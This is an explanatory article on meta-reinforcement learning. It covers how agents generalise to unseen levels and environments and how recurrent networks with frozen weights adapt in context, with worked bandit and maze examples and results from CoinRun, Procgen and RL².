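# Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to learn? Generalisation to unseen environments and adaptation after training

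## What does it mean for an agent to generalise, and what would it mean to learn to learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that its actions lead to more reward over time. The method has produced programs that play Go, steer balloons through the stratosphere and control robots walking over rough ground. But it tends to need a vast amount of practice, and much of the research has tested agents in the same environment where they practised.

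An agent generalises if it does well in an environment that was not part of its training. Learning to learn is more demanding, because training must teach the agent how to get better at an unfamiliar environment by practising in it. Researchers call training with this aim meta-reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a trade-off in which a slow learning process that needs a lot of data produces a fast one that needs little.

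### An agent in a maze

A simple example comes from *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which uses small, randomly generated mazes, five cells to a side, with a target somewhere in each. The agent sees only what is in front of it. It receives +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for every time step and −0.001 for each bump into a wall. A run lasts at most 250 steps. Ignoring bumps, the agent's total reward is 0 if it reaches the target in 25 steps, −1 if it takes 50, and −10 if it never gets there.

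The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into actions. Here the rule is a neural network. A picture goes in, the network combines it with a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights, and a probability for each possible move comes out. In symbols, $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$ under the weights $\theta$. The score of one run is its return,

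$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number at or just below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. Training changes $\theta$ in many small steps, each meant to raise the average $G$.

A task is one particular maze, with its walls, target and reward. The training distribution is the set of mazes that training draws from, along with how often each one comes up. Duan and colleagues trained on 1,000 mazes and tested on 1,000 held-out tasks, which were mazes they had generated separately. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common measure called the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on the test tasks. They point out that a small gap doesn't prove skill, because an agent that moves at random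 will do about equally badly on both.

### What the agent cannot see

The agent cannot see past the next wall of the maze, and what it does see may not reveal which of the many possible mazes it is in. Researchers call such a situation partially observable. Beck and colleagues show that adapting to a new task is also a partially observable problem, because the agent cannot observe the task's identity directly and has to infer it from what happens when it acts.

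The best policy therefore generally depends on the agent's history. Suppose two mazes look the same at the first fork, but the target is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent whose policy uses only the current view has to treat both forks alike. It can go left every time or choose at random every time, however many times it has been there. An agent with memory can go left once, find a dead end, and go right from then on.

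Neural networks get this memory in two main ways. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it revises at every step:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1}).$$

The new state depends on the old state, the current observation, the previous action and the reward that followed it, and the network uses $h_t$ to choose its next action. The inputs must include the reward because the agent does not know in advance what the task rewards. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, instead uses a context, which holds a record for each recent step, and computes at every new step how much weight to give each record. This memory grows with the length of the sequence, up to whatever limit the designers set, while the hidden state stays the same size however long the run lasts.

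### Learning in the weights and learning in memory

During training, an outer loop draws a maze, lets the agent act in it, adjusts the weights and moves on to another maze. Within one maze, the weights can stay fixed while the hidden state or context stores what the agent has come across, and any adaptation that results is the inner loop. (Beck and colleagues use "inner loop" more broadly, to include methods that also alter weights within a task.) The weights are frozen once training ends, so any further improvement has to come from memory.

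This is usually called in-context reinforcement learning. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, apply the term only when the context contains evidence that lets the model change its later decisions in a direction relevant to the task. A network that merely follows an instruction in its prompt does not qualify. They also note that this kind of learning can fail when the environment changes. For example, if somebody moved the walls halfway through, the record of the old layout would hinder the agent.

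The literature has no standard terms for the timescales involved. Duan and colleagues call one run through a maze an "episode" and a series of runs through the same maze a "trial". *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which introduced DeepMind's AdA agent, uses "trial" for the single run and "episode" for the series, and notes the reversal in a footnote. "Attempt" and "lifetime" are plainer terms. An attempt is one run at a task, from its starting state until the environment resets. A lifetime is a series of attempts at one task, across which the agent keeps its memory. When the lifetime ends, the memory is wiped and a new task begins.

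Lifetimes matter because of what the outer loop maximises. Write $p(M)$ for the training distribution, $G_k$ for the return of the $k$-th attempt and $H$ for the number of attempts in a lifetime. In slightly simplified notation, the objective that Beck and colleagues give is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{k=K+1}^{H} G_k\right].$$

The first $K$ attempts are practice and don't count towards the total, so with $K = 0$ every attempt counts. If a lifetime has two attempts and both count, an agent that searches for 60 steps on the first and then walks straight to the target in 20 on the second takes 80 steps in total. An agent that takes a 45-step route each time takes 90. Training on the total therefore favours the first agent even though its first attempt is slower, whereas training on single attempts would favour the second.

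The formula takes an expectation only over tasks from $p(M)$, so training does not directly reward an inner loop for working on tasks outside that distribution. Beck and colleagues count this as one of the method's drawbacks, because fitting a learning algorithm to a set of training tasks may narrow the range of tasks on which it is useful.

### Four behaviours and their curves

"The agent did well in a new maze" could describe several different things. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, distinguish them by whether performance improves as the network gains experience of the task, and whether it holds up on tasks that were not in training. They studied networks that learned to classify images, but both tests also apply to agents. A researcher can freeze an agent's weights, give it ten attempts at one maze and plot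 its score on each attempt, then do the same with a held-out maze.

| Behaviour | Curve on a training maze | Curve on a held-out maze |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | High from the first attempt, then flat | Low and flat |
| Zero-shot generalisation | High from the first attempt, then flat | About as high, and flat |
| Task identification | Starts lower and rises | Rises only if the maze closely resembles a training maze |
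| General learning procedure | Starts lower and rises | Rises, even in environments quite unlike the training mazes |

A memorising agent has in effect stored a route for each training maze. It can use the right route immediately only if something in the opening view, such as an unusual wall texture, identifies the maze. Without that clue, the agent must rely on task identification, exploring until its path so far matches a training maze and then following the stored route for that maze. Zero-shot generalisation doesn't require a stored maze. An agent that always follows the left-hand wall will get through many mazes on its first attempt, but it will behave the same way on its tenth. An agent with a general learning procedure would learn the layout of whatever maze it entered, use that knowledge on the next attempt, and do something comparably useful in environments that aren't mazes.

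The difference matters for predicting how an agent will behave. Kirk and colleagues observe that auditors of a high-stakes system would probably have to repeat their checks after every update to its weights, which they can avoid if the policy performs well without updates. But an agent that learns in memory can change its behaviour without a weight update, so good behaviour on the first attempt is weaker evidence of how it will behave on the fiftieth.

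On a real curve, a "high" first attempt means one as high as a good search can get, since no amount of training reveals where a randomly placed target is. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* argues more generally that any agent of limited ability will face tasks where carrying over old behaviour cannot succeed but quick learning from feedback can make progress. A first attempt can also be low because training that allows practice without penalty rewards an agent for taking risks early. A flat curve does not rule out the use of memory. Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot performance as the score within a single attempt and allow the policy to adapt during it, so an agent can use its memory to avoid a dead end it entered a minute ago, and a plot of whole attempts will not show this.

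Whether an evaluation shows that an agent is learning also depends on which scores are reported. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes evaluating a policy by its total return over the first $k$ attempts at a new task. This is a sensible measure of usefulness, but a good left-hand-rule agent and an agent that starts slowly and improves quickly can have the same total. Separate scores for each attempt are needed to tell them apart. In Duan and colleagues' maze experiment, for instance, successful runs in held-out small mazes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, which rules out a policy that starts afresh each time.

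An agent whose performance rises on a held-out maze may be learning the maze, or it may only be identifying a similar one from training. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a hypothesis about why early in-context reinforcement-learning agents did well only on tasks similar to those in training. Under this hypothesis, the network identifies the training task most similar to the current one and acts as if it were in that task. With a thousand small mazes in training, some will be a fair match for almost any new maze of the same size, so it matters how much the test mazes differ from the training mazes.

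### How far away is the new environment?

The test closest to training is a new instance of a familiar task, such as another five-by-five maze from the same generator. Many benchmarks test this kind of generalisation. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range of levels the generator can produce. An agent that succeeds has not simply memorised its training levels. Kirk and colleagues regard the easier version, which trains on all but a few held-out levels, as a test of generalisation only in a weak sense.

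New combinations of familiar parts are somewhat further from the training environments. Suppose that every small maze in training has brick walls and every large one has stone walls, and the test is a large maze with brick walls. The agent has trained on large mazes and with brick walls, but never on both together. If its policy treats brick as a sign that the target is close, it will make mistakes. Kirk and colleagues call this case combinatorial interpolation and distinguish it from extrapolation, where some feature takes a value outside the training range. Duan and colleagues also tested extrapolation by moving their agent from five-by-five mazes to nine-by-nine ones. The larger maze is harder to place on this scale, since its size is new but the kind of task is not.

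The most distant form of generalisation is to new kinds of task. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games including Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others such as Mastermind and a maze. The rules, observations and winning strategies all differ between games, so a fixed trick learned in one is of little help in the next. Even this is not a fully clean test of generalisation, because a language model has very probably seen the rules of Mastermind in its training text.

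Most work in the field stays well short of that. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) explain in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that, by convention, tasks from one distribution share a space of possible observations, and Beck and colleagues add that they commonly share actions too. Only the reward, the dynamics and the starting conditions vary. "Unseen" in a paper's title or abstract therefore often means unseen within rather narrow limits. Results drop when researchers go beyond those limits. For example, *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gains on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, but finds that entirely new environments remain hard for every method it compares.

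The distance between training and test tasks also determines what can be concluded when an agent improves during testing. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when an agent with frozen weights improves on test tasks drastically different from its training tasks, memory of the training tasks cannot explain the improvement, and the only plausible explanation seems to be some process of reinforcement learning inside the network. The first claim holds if the tasks really are that different, which is less common than the word "unseen" suggests. The second is harder to justify, because a stored exploration routine, such as "try each option once and return to whichever gave the most reward", would also produce improvement in many environments, and whether such a routine counts as learning is disputed.

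## How well do trained policies cope with environments they have never seen?

An agent that gets no practice in a new environment has to rely on what it learned in training. Researchers usually measure how well it copes by the generalisation gap, which is its average return on training tasks minus its average return on held-out ones. For years they could not measure this gap on the most common benchmarks, because they trained and tested agents on the same games.

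### How many training levels does it take?

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure the gap between an agent's performance on its training levels and on unseen ones. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers have an almost endless supply and can easily keep some levels back for testing.

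The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They trained one more agent on a new level every time, so it saw about two million levels in all. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers then scored each agent on new levels from the same generator, without further training. They ran the experiment with two image-processing networks, one shallow and one deeper.

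| Training levels | Shallow: training | Shallow: held-out | Shallow: gap | Deep: training | Deep: held-out | Deep: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
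| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Scores are out of 100 and, since the coin is the only reward, give the percentage of levels completed. The gap between training and new levels is calculated from unrounded scores. With 100 training levels, both networks complete almost every training level and fail a third of the new ones. The deep network needs about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap below two points, and the shallow one needs 16,000. The gap can also shrink because an agent does worse on its training levels. This accounts for nine of the 21 points by which the shallow network's gap shrinks between 100 and 4,000 levels.

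Cobbe and colleagues found it harder to get agents to generalise in mazes than in CoinRun. They generated mazes from 3 to 25 cells a side and gave the agent a recurrent network because it could see only the cells around it. With 1,000 training mazes, the number Duan and colleagues used for their small mazes, the agent solved 92% of the training mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap was still 12 percentage points with 16,000 training mazes and fell below one point only with 64,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that mazes are harder because the agent has to store and recall past experience, but they leave open whether another kind of recurrent network would do better.

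A high score on new CoinRun levels doesn't establish what the agent is pursuing, because the coin is always at the far end of the level. In a later experiment, researchers moved the coin, and an agent ignored it.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to 16 games, the Procgen benchmark. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that as many as 10,000 were needed to close the gap between scores on training levels and on unseen ones. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the training score, even though more levels are harder to memorise. The researchers attribute this to the mix of difficulty in large sets, where skills learned on easy levels carry over to hard ones.

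The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much like the older Atari benchmark. Each attempt started at level one, and the agent moved on whenever it completed a level. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

When an agent performs as well on new generated levels as on its training levels, this shows only that it generalises to levels from the same generator. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that training on generated levels could overcome overfitting to a fixed set, but that agents could then overfit to the distribution of generated levels. An agent with no generalisation gap on new CoinRun levels might therefore do badly on a level that a person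 designed.

### What kind of variety helps?

More recent work starts from models that are already fairly capable. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In their main experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up household objects, and the model initially succeeded about 30% of the time. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. Each task was one object in one scene, and the number of objects and the number of scenes per object increased together, up to 12 objects with 12 scenes each.

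The researchers compared three training methods. In filtered fine-tuning, the model imitates its own successful attempts. The other two methods use a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each decision, it draws 32 possible movements and carries out the one with the highest estimate. OGPO uses the critic's estimates to update the model's weights.

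Training on a single task made the model worse at picking up objects outside the training set. As the number of tasks grew, the two methods with a critic stopped causing forgetting and instead improved on the original model, by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 on new objects. Filtered fine-tuning gained much less.

The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. Training with OGPO on up to 16 scenes of a single object improved the model in new scenes but barely improved it on new objects. Adding objects instead, with one scene each, improved it on both. This may be because a new object often needs a new grip, whereas a new scene mostly just looks different.

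Similarity to the training objects seems to explain much of the transfer. Success with forks and knives rose once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grasp. But even with 144 training tasks, the OGPO model picked up wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the original model, while best-of-N sampling reached 44%.

These gains are large and took far fewer tasks than Procgen needed levels, but the two results are only loosely comparable. The "unseen" objects were new to the reinforcement learning, but the original model could already pick them up 29% of the time. All the experiments were in simulation. On LIBERO, a robot benchmark whose tasks differ much more from one another, Korniak and colleagues trained on up to 64 tasks with filtered fine-tuning and best-of-N sampling. They found no improvement on the 25 held-out tasks.

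### One policy for every environment

In the robot study, single-task specialists scored slightly higher on average on their own training tasks than the models trained on many tasks. Domain randomisation can involve a similar trade-off. In this method, the simulator randomly changes properties such as friction, mass or surface texture, usually at the start of each attempt, and the agent trains across all the variations. Roboticists use it because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy that works in many slightly wrong simulations is more likely to work on the real robot.

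The drawback is that the policy has to work on average over environments it cannot distinguish. Biedenkapp (2026) gives an extreme example in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*. The environment has a hidden setting $c$, either 0 or 1, and the agent chooses an action $a$, also 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if $a$ and $c$ differ and 0 if they match. If both settings are equally common, an agent that cannot observe $c$ earns 0.5 on average whichever action it picks, while an agent that can observe $c$ can earn 1 every time. Real tasks are rarely this extreme, but a walking robot that may or may not be carrying a load is likely to end up with a gait that is tolerable in both cases but ideal in neither. Training for the worst case makes this compromise more pronounced, because the policy becomes cautious in every environment.

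Contextual reinforcement learning gives the policy the missing information about its environment as a set of numbers, such as the mass of a payload. These numbers are called the context, which is unrelated to a transformer's context. The policy changes from $\pi(a \mid s)$, which depends only on the current state $s$, to $\pi(a \mid s, c)$, which also depends on the context $c$.

This extra input should help, and sometimes it does. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) compared policies with and without it on three simulated tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole of varying length on a cart. In BipedalWalker and CarRacing it controls a walking robot and a car, each with a payload whose position varies. The researchers tested pole lengths and payload positions both inside and outside the training range. They also tried changing these values during each training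 attempt, in waves, jumps or gradual drifts, but always kept them constant within each test.

| Training | CartPole | BipedalWalker | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value, given to the policy | 429 | 31 | −86 |
| Constant value, hidden | 410 | 92 | 104 |
| Best changing schedule, value given | 468 | 151 | −35 |
| Best changing schedule, value hidden | 463 | 131 | 592 |

With constant values, the extra input helped a little in CartPole and hurt in the other two environments. A policy could ignore the payload's position, so the harm must come from training rather than from the information itself. Mráz and Biedenkapp suspect that the walker overfitted to the three payload positions it trained on, and they report that the CarRacing policies with the extra input improved for a while and then got worse. The results also vary widely between runs. For the CarRacing policy with a constant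 hidden value, the middle half of the scores ranges from −59 to 379, with only five runs.

The changing schedules look better throughout, but those rows show the best of many schedules, chosen using the same scores the table reports, so they probably overstate the benefit.

An agent can also work out the missing number for itself. In Biedenkapp's example, an agent that can see its reward needs only one action to discover $c$. If $c$ stays the same for 20 actions, an agent with memory earns 19.5 on average and one without memory earns 10. Roboticists often build policies that estimate the environment's properties from recent observations, and a well-known robot hand adapts to disturbances using a recurrent network.

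### Why a fully visible environment can still hide something

In domain randomisation, designers deliberately hide the environment's settings from the agent. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that training on a limited number of levels has much the same effect, even if the agent can see everything on the screen.

Their first example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of one enclosure after another, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. It can learn to read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo the map is just as complete, but if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows.

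The general argument goes like this. Let $D$ be everything the agent has met in training, and let $M$ be a complete description of how the environment behaves on every level, including the levels that training left out. Many different $M$ fit the same $D$. They agree about the training levels and disagree about others. Given a prior $P(M)$, which says how probable each description was to begin with, Bayes' rule yields the posterior $P(M \mid D)$, the probability of each description after training. The return to expect from a policy $\pi$ on a test is then

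$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

In a different problem, a program draws one $M$ from the posterior at the start of each attempt, and the agent acts in it until the attempt ends. The same formula gives a policy's average return in this problem, so the policy that is best here is also the best one for generalising. But this problem is partially observable, because the agent cannot see which $M$ it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

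Earlier work on POMDPs implies that the best policy here generally needs memory, because what happens early in an attempt is evidence about $M$. The best policy without memory may act partly at random. Standard training methods that treat the training levels as the whole environment are instead designed to find a policy with no memory and no randomness.

### The guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and has to say which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess scores 0 and ends the attempt. A wrong guess loses 1 point, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, for up to 20 steps. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with a standard algorithm. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it reached the step limit.

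Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1. An agent that always answers "shirt" can expect

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -8.$$

An agent that eliminates wrong answers says "shirt", then "coat", then "dress", and can expect

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.5.$$

This policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns a higher expected reward given the training distribution and everything the agent has observed so far.

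An agent without memory cannot rule out answers it has already tried, but it can avoid repeating the same wrong answer indefinitely by guessing at random. If it gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_y$, and $p_y$ is the probability that $y$ is correct, the expected number of wrong guesses (ignoring the time limit) is $\sum_y p_y(1/\pi_y - 1)$. This is smallest when $\pi_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. In the example, the agent should say "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%, which gives an expected score of about −1.7.

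All three policies score 0 on the training pictures, where the agent knows every answer, so training on a fixed set gives it no reason to prefer elimination to stubbornness. Their scores differ only when the agent sees a picture it cannot classify.

The argument also helps to explain a result from CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, such as masking random patches of the image or penalising large weights. Adding randomness helped most, either by making the agent's choices more random or by overriding some of its actions. It may have helped because randomness is a crude substitute for memory in the epistemic POMDP.

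Randomness has to come at the right decisions. Imagine a path that forks 20 times, with a goal at either the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and keeps going that way, so it succeeds on half its tries. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other 19 forks, its success rate drops to about 7%.

### What the argument assumes

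The equation holds if the true environment is drawn from the prior and the training levels come from that environment. It gives no guarantee for an environment to which the prior assigns zero probability. For a video game that the agent sees as images, no one can write down a realistic prior or compute the exact posterior, so practical methods can only approximate the Bayes-optimal policy.

Uncertainty also does no harm if a single policy is best under every description that fits the data, but being best under most of them isn't enough. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in an environment with a probability of 99% and loses 200 points per step in the alternative, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is the best policy in 99% of cases, yet it averages $0.99 - 2 = -1.01$ points per step. Ghosh and colleagues use constructed cases of this kind to prove that ordinary policies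 can be arbitrarily worse than the Bayes-optimal one. These proofs concern the worst case and don't show how large the gap usually is.

Evidence from less artificial tasks is encouraging but covers only part of the claim. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 Procgen levels, penalised them for disagreeing and combined them into one. On new levels, the combined policy beat a standard agent in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, the standard agent's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than moving at random, and the combined policy avoided this. The experiment supports hedging between different explanations of the training data, but it does not test whether adapting within an attempt helps, because none of these policies has a memory.

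In this argument, the agent is also scored on a single attempt. This favours policies that quickly use what they already know over policies that explore thoroughly, because the agent has less time to benefit from exploring than it would in a lifetime of several attempts.

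## How can a network with frozen weights learn from experience?

In 2016 two research groups began training recurrent networks on the reward from whole lifetimes of several attempts, so that exploring on one attempt could increase the reward on later ones. Duan and colleagues called their version RL², because one reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a network that then acts as another. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind developed nearly the same method in parallel in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016).

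### One lifetime, step by step

Training in RL² repeats the following cycle.

1. A program draws a task from the training distribution and resets the network's hidden state.
2. At every step the network receives the current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that is 1 if an attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise.
3. The network updates its hidden state and uses it to choose the next action.
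4. When an attempt ends, the environment returns to a starting state, but the hidden state carries over.
5. After the last attempt, the lifetime is over. The training algorithm collects many lifetimes, adjusts the weights to raise the average total reward, and starts again with new tasks.

After training, the weights stay frozen, so any further adaptation happens in the hidden state. This adaptation depends on the reward input. When Wang and colleagues removed it, their agents did no better than chance, even on the easiest problems.

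Written step by step, and with every attempt counting, the lifetime objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps in the whole lifetime. Both groups used training algorithms that build on the same basic rule, which moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \sum_{t'=t}^{N-1} \gamma^{t'} r_{t'}\right].$$

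The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more probable. The rule multiplies it by all the reward from that step to the end of the lifetime. If a detour on the first attempt reveals a shortcut, the reward that the shortcut brings on later attempts makes such detours more probable in future lifetimes. If the inner sum stopped at the end of the attempt, the detour would count only as wasted time.

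### Two arms and two pulls

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot-machine levers, or arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Suppose there are two arms, and each pull pays either 1 or nothing. For each new task, a program draws the two chances independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent gets two pulls.

An agent that decides in advance which arms to pull earns 0.5 per pull on average, or 1.0 in total. An agent with memory can use the result of the first pull. A win raises the expected payout of that arm from 1/2 to 2/3 (the average of $p^2$, which is 1/3, divided by the average of $p$, which is 1/2). A loss lowers it to 1/3, while the expected payout of the untried arm is still 1/2. The best rule is therefore to stay after a win and switch after a loss, which earns

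$$0.5 + \left(0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1.083.$$

Training on many such tasks pushes a network towards this rule. The network can then apply the rule to pairs of arms that were not in its training, even though its weights are frozen.

The agent's rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss fails on a machine where exactly one arm pays on each pull and the paying arm alternates. After a win, the other arm is about to pay, and after a loss, the arm that just failed is about to pay, so the agent always loses its second pull. It earns 0.5 on average, all from the first pull, while an agent that pulls the same arm twice always earns 1. The learned rule depends on the training distribution, so training on alternating machines would produce the opposite rule, which earns 1.5 on those machines but only 0.917 on the original arms.

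Wang and colleagues tested a milder mismatch. They trained some agents on pairs of arms whose chances of reward were independent and others on linked pairs, whose chances added up to 1, so that pulling either arm gave information about both. The agents trained on linked arms did better than the others on linked arms but worse on independent ones, presumably because they still drew conclusions about one arm from the other. Agents trained only on linked chances of 0.25 and 0.75 still did well when the researchers drew the chances from the whole range, as long as the two added up to 1.

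### What the agent has to remember

If the arms' chances are fixed, the order of wins and losses doesn't matter. With uniformly drawn chances, an arm that has won $w$ times and lost $l$ times has an expected payout of

$$\hat{p} = \frac{w+1}{w+l+2}.$$

The number of wins and losses on each arm is a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that is as useful for future decisions as the complete record. Ten pulls on two arms can produce more than a million histories ($4^{10}$) but only 286 sets of counts, so the network's hidden state only has to distinguish those 286 cases. The sufficient statistic depends on the task. On the alternating machine, the last pull and its result are enough to predict which arm will win next, so the network doesn't need the totals.

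For tasks in general, the sufficient statistic is a belief, $b_t(M) = p(M \mid \text{history})$, which gives the probability of each possible task given everything the agent has observed. The current state together with this belief is called the hyperstate. The hyperstate contains all the information relevant to the agent's decision, so an agent that knows it faces a decision problem with no hidden part. This problem is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes to Duff (2002).

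For a bandit with $n$ pulls left, the highest total the agent can expect is

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \left[\hat{p}_a\left(1 + V_{n-1}(b_{a,\text{win}})\right) + (1-\hat{p}_a)\, V_{n-1}(b_{a,\text{loss}})\right],$$

with $V_0 = 0$. Here $b_{a,\text{win}}$ and $b_{a,\text{loss}}$ are the beliefs that would follow a win or a loss on arm $a$. The equation contains no term for curiosity. Information matters only because it changes later choices.

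Suppose one arm has won five times and lost four, so its expected payout is 6/11, or 0.545, while an untried arm's is 0.5. With one pull left, the agent should take the familiar arm. With two left, starting with the familiar arm earns 1.091 on average, but starting with the untried arm earns $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.545 = 1.106$. The agent should accept a slightly worse first pull because the result may improve the second. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) stress in *VariBAD* that a Bayes-optimal agent explores only as much as helps it earn more in the time available. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times early on to test the grip, even though this slows the first run.

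Zintgraf and colleagues use a small grid with a hidden goal to show how much a good search plan can matter. The Bayes-optimal agent systematically searches the cells where the goal could be. From the second attempt onwards, it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. A simpler method, posterior sampling, picks one possible goal at random, walks straight there, and picks another if the goal isn't there. It keeps crossing cells it has already checked and needs six attempts to do as well.

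The grid is small enough to solve exactly, but most interesting problems are not. The designer may not know how to describe the possible environments, updating the belief may take too much computation, and planning over all possible future beliefs usually takes too much. VariBAD therefore trains one network to estimate the belief and another to act on it. RL² has no separate belief, so whatever the agent has worked out about the task is in its hidden state.

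There is still reason to expect RL² to approach Bayes-optimal behaviour. It is trained to maximise average reward over the training distribution, and the Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the one with the highest average. But training may not find that policy. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument for networks that predict rather than act. They note that a large enough network can represent the optimal solution and that trained networks often come close to it in practice, but they know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will reach it.

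### How good are the learned procedures?

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed bandit algorithms. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that combines its expected payout with the value of learning more about it. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average payout, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout probability for each arm from the current belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The greedy method always pulls the arm with the highest average payout so far. The figures below are average total rewards over 1,000 new problems.

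| Pulls, arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100, 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500, 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500, 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² does as well as the best of these methods at 10 and 100 pulls. It can score slightly above the Gittins index because the index is optimal only for an endless game in which later rewards count for less, and the researchers had to approximate it. But the ten-pull results are weak evidence of learned exploration because the greedy method does almost as well.

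With 500 pulls and 50 arms, RL² falls clearly behind the Gittins index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore store and use the necessary information, but the outer loop had not found weights that made it do so.

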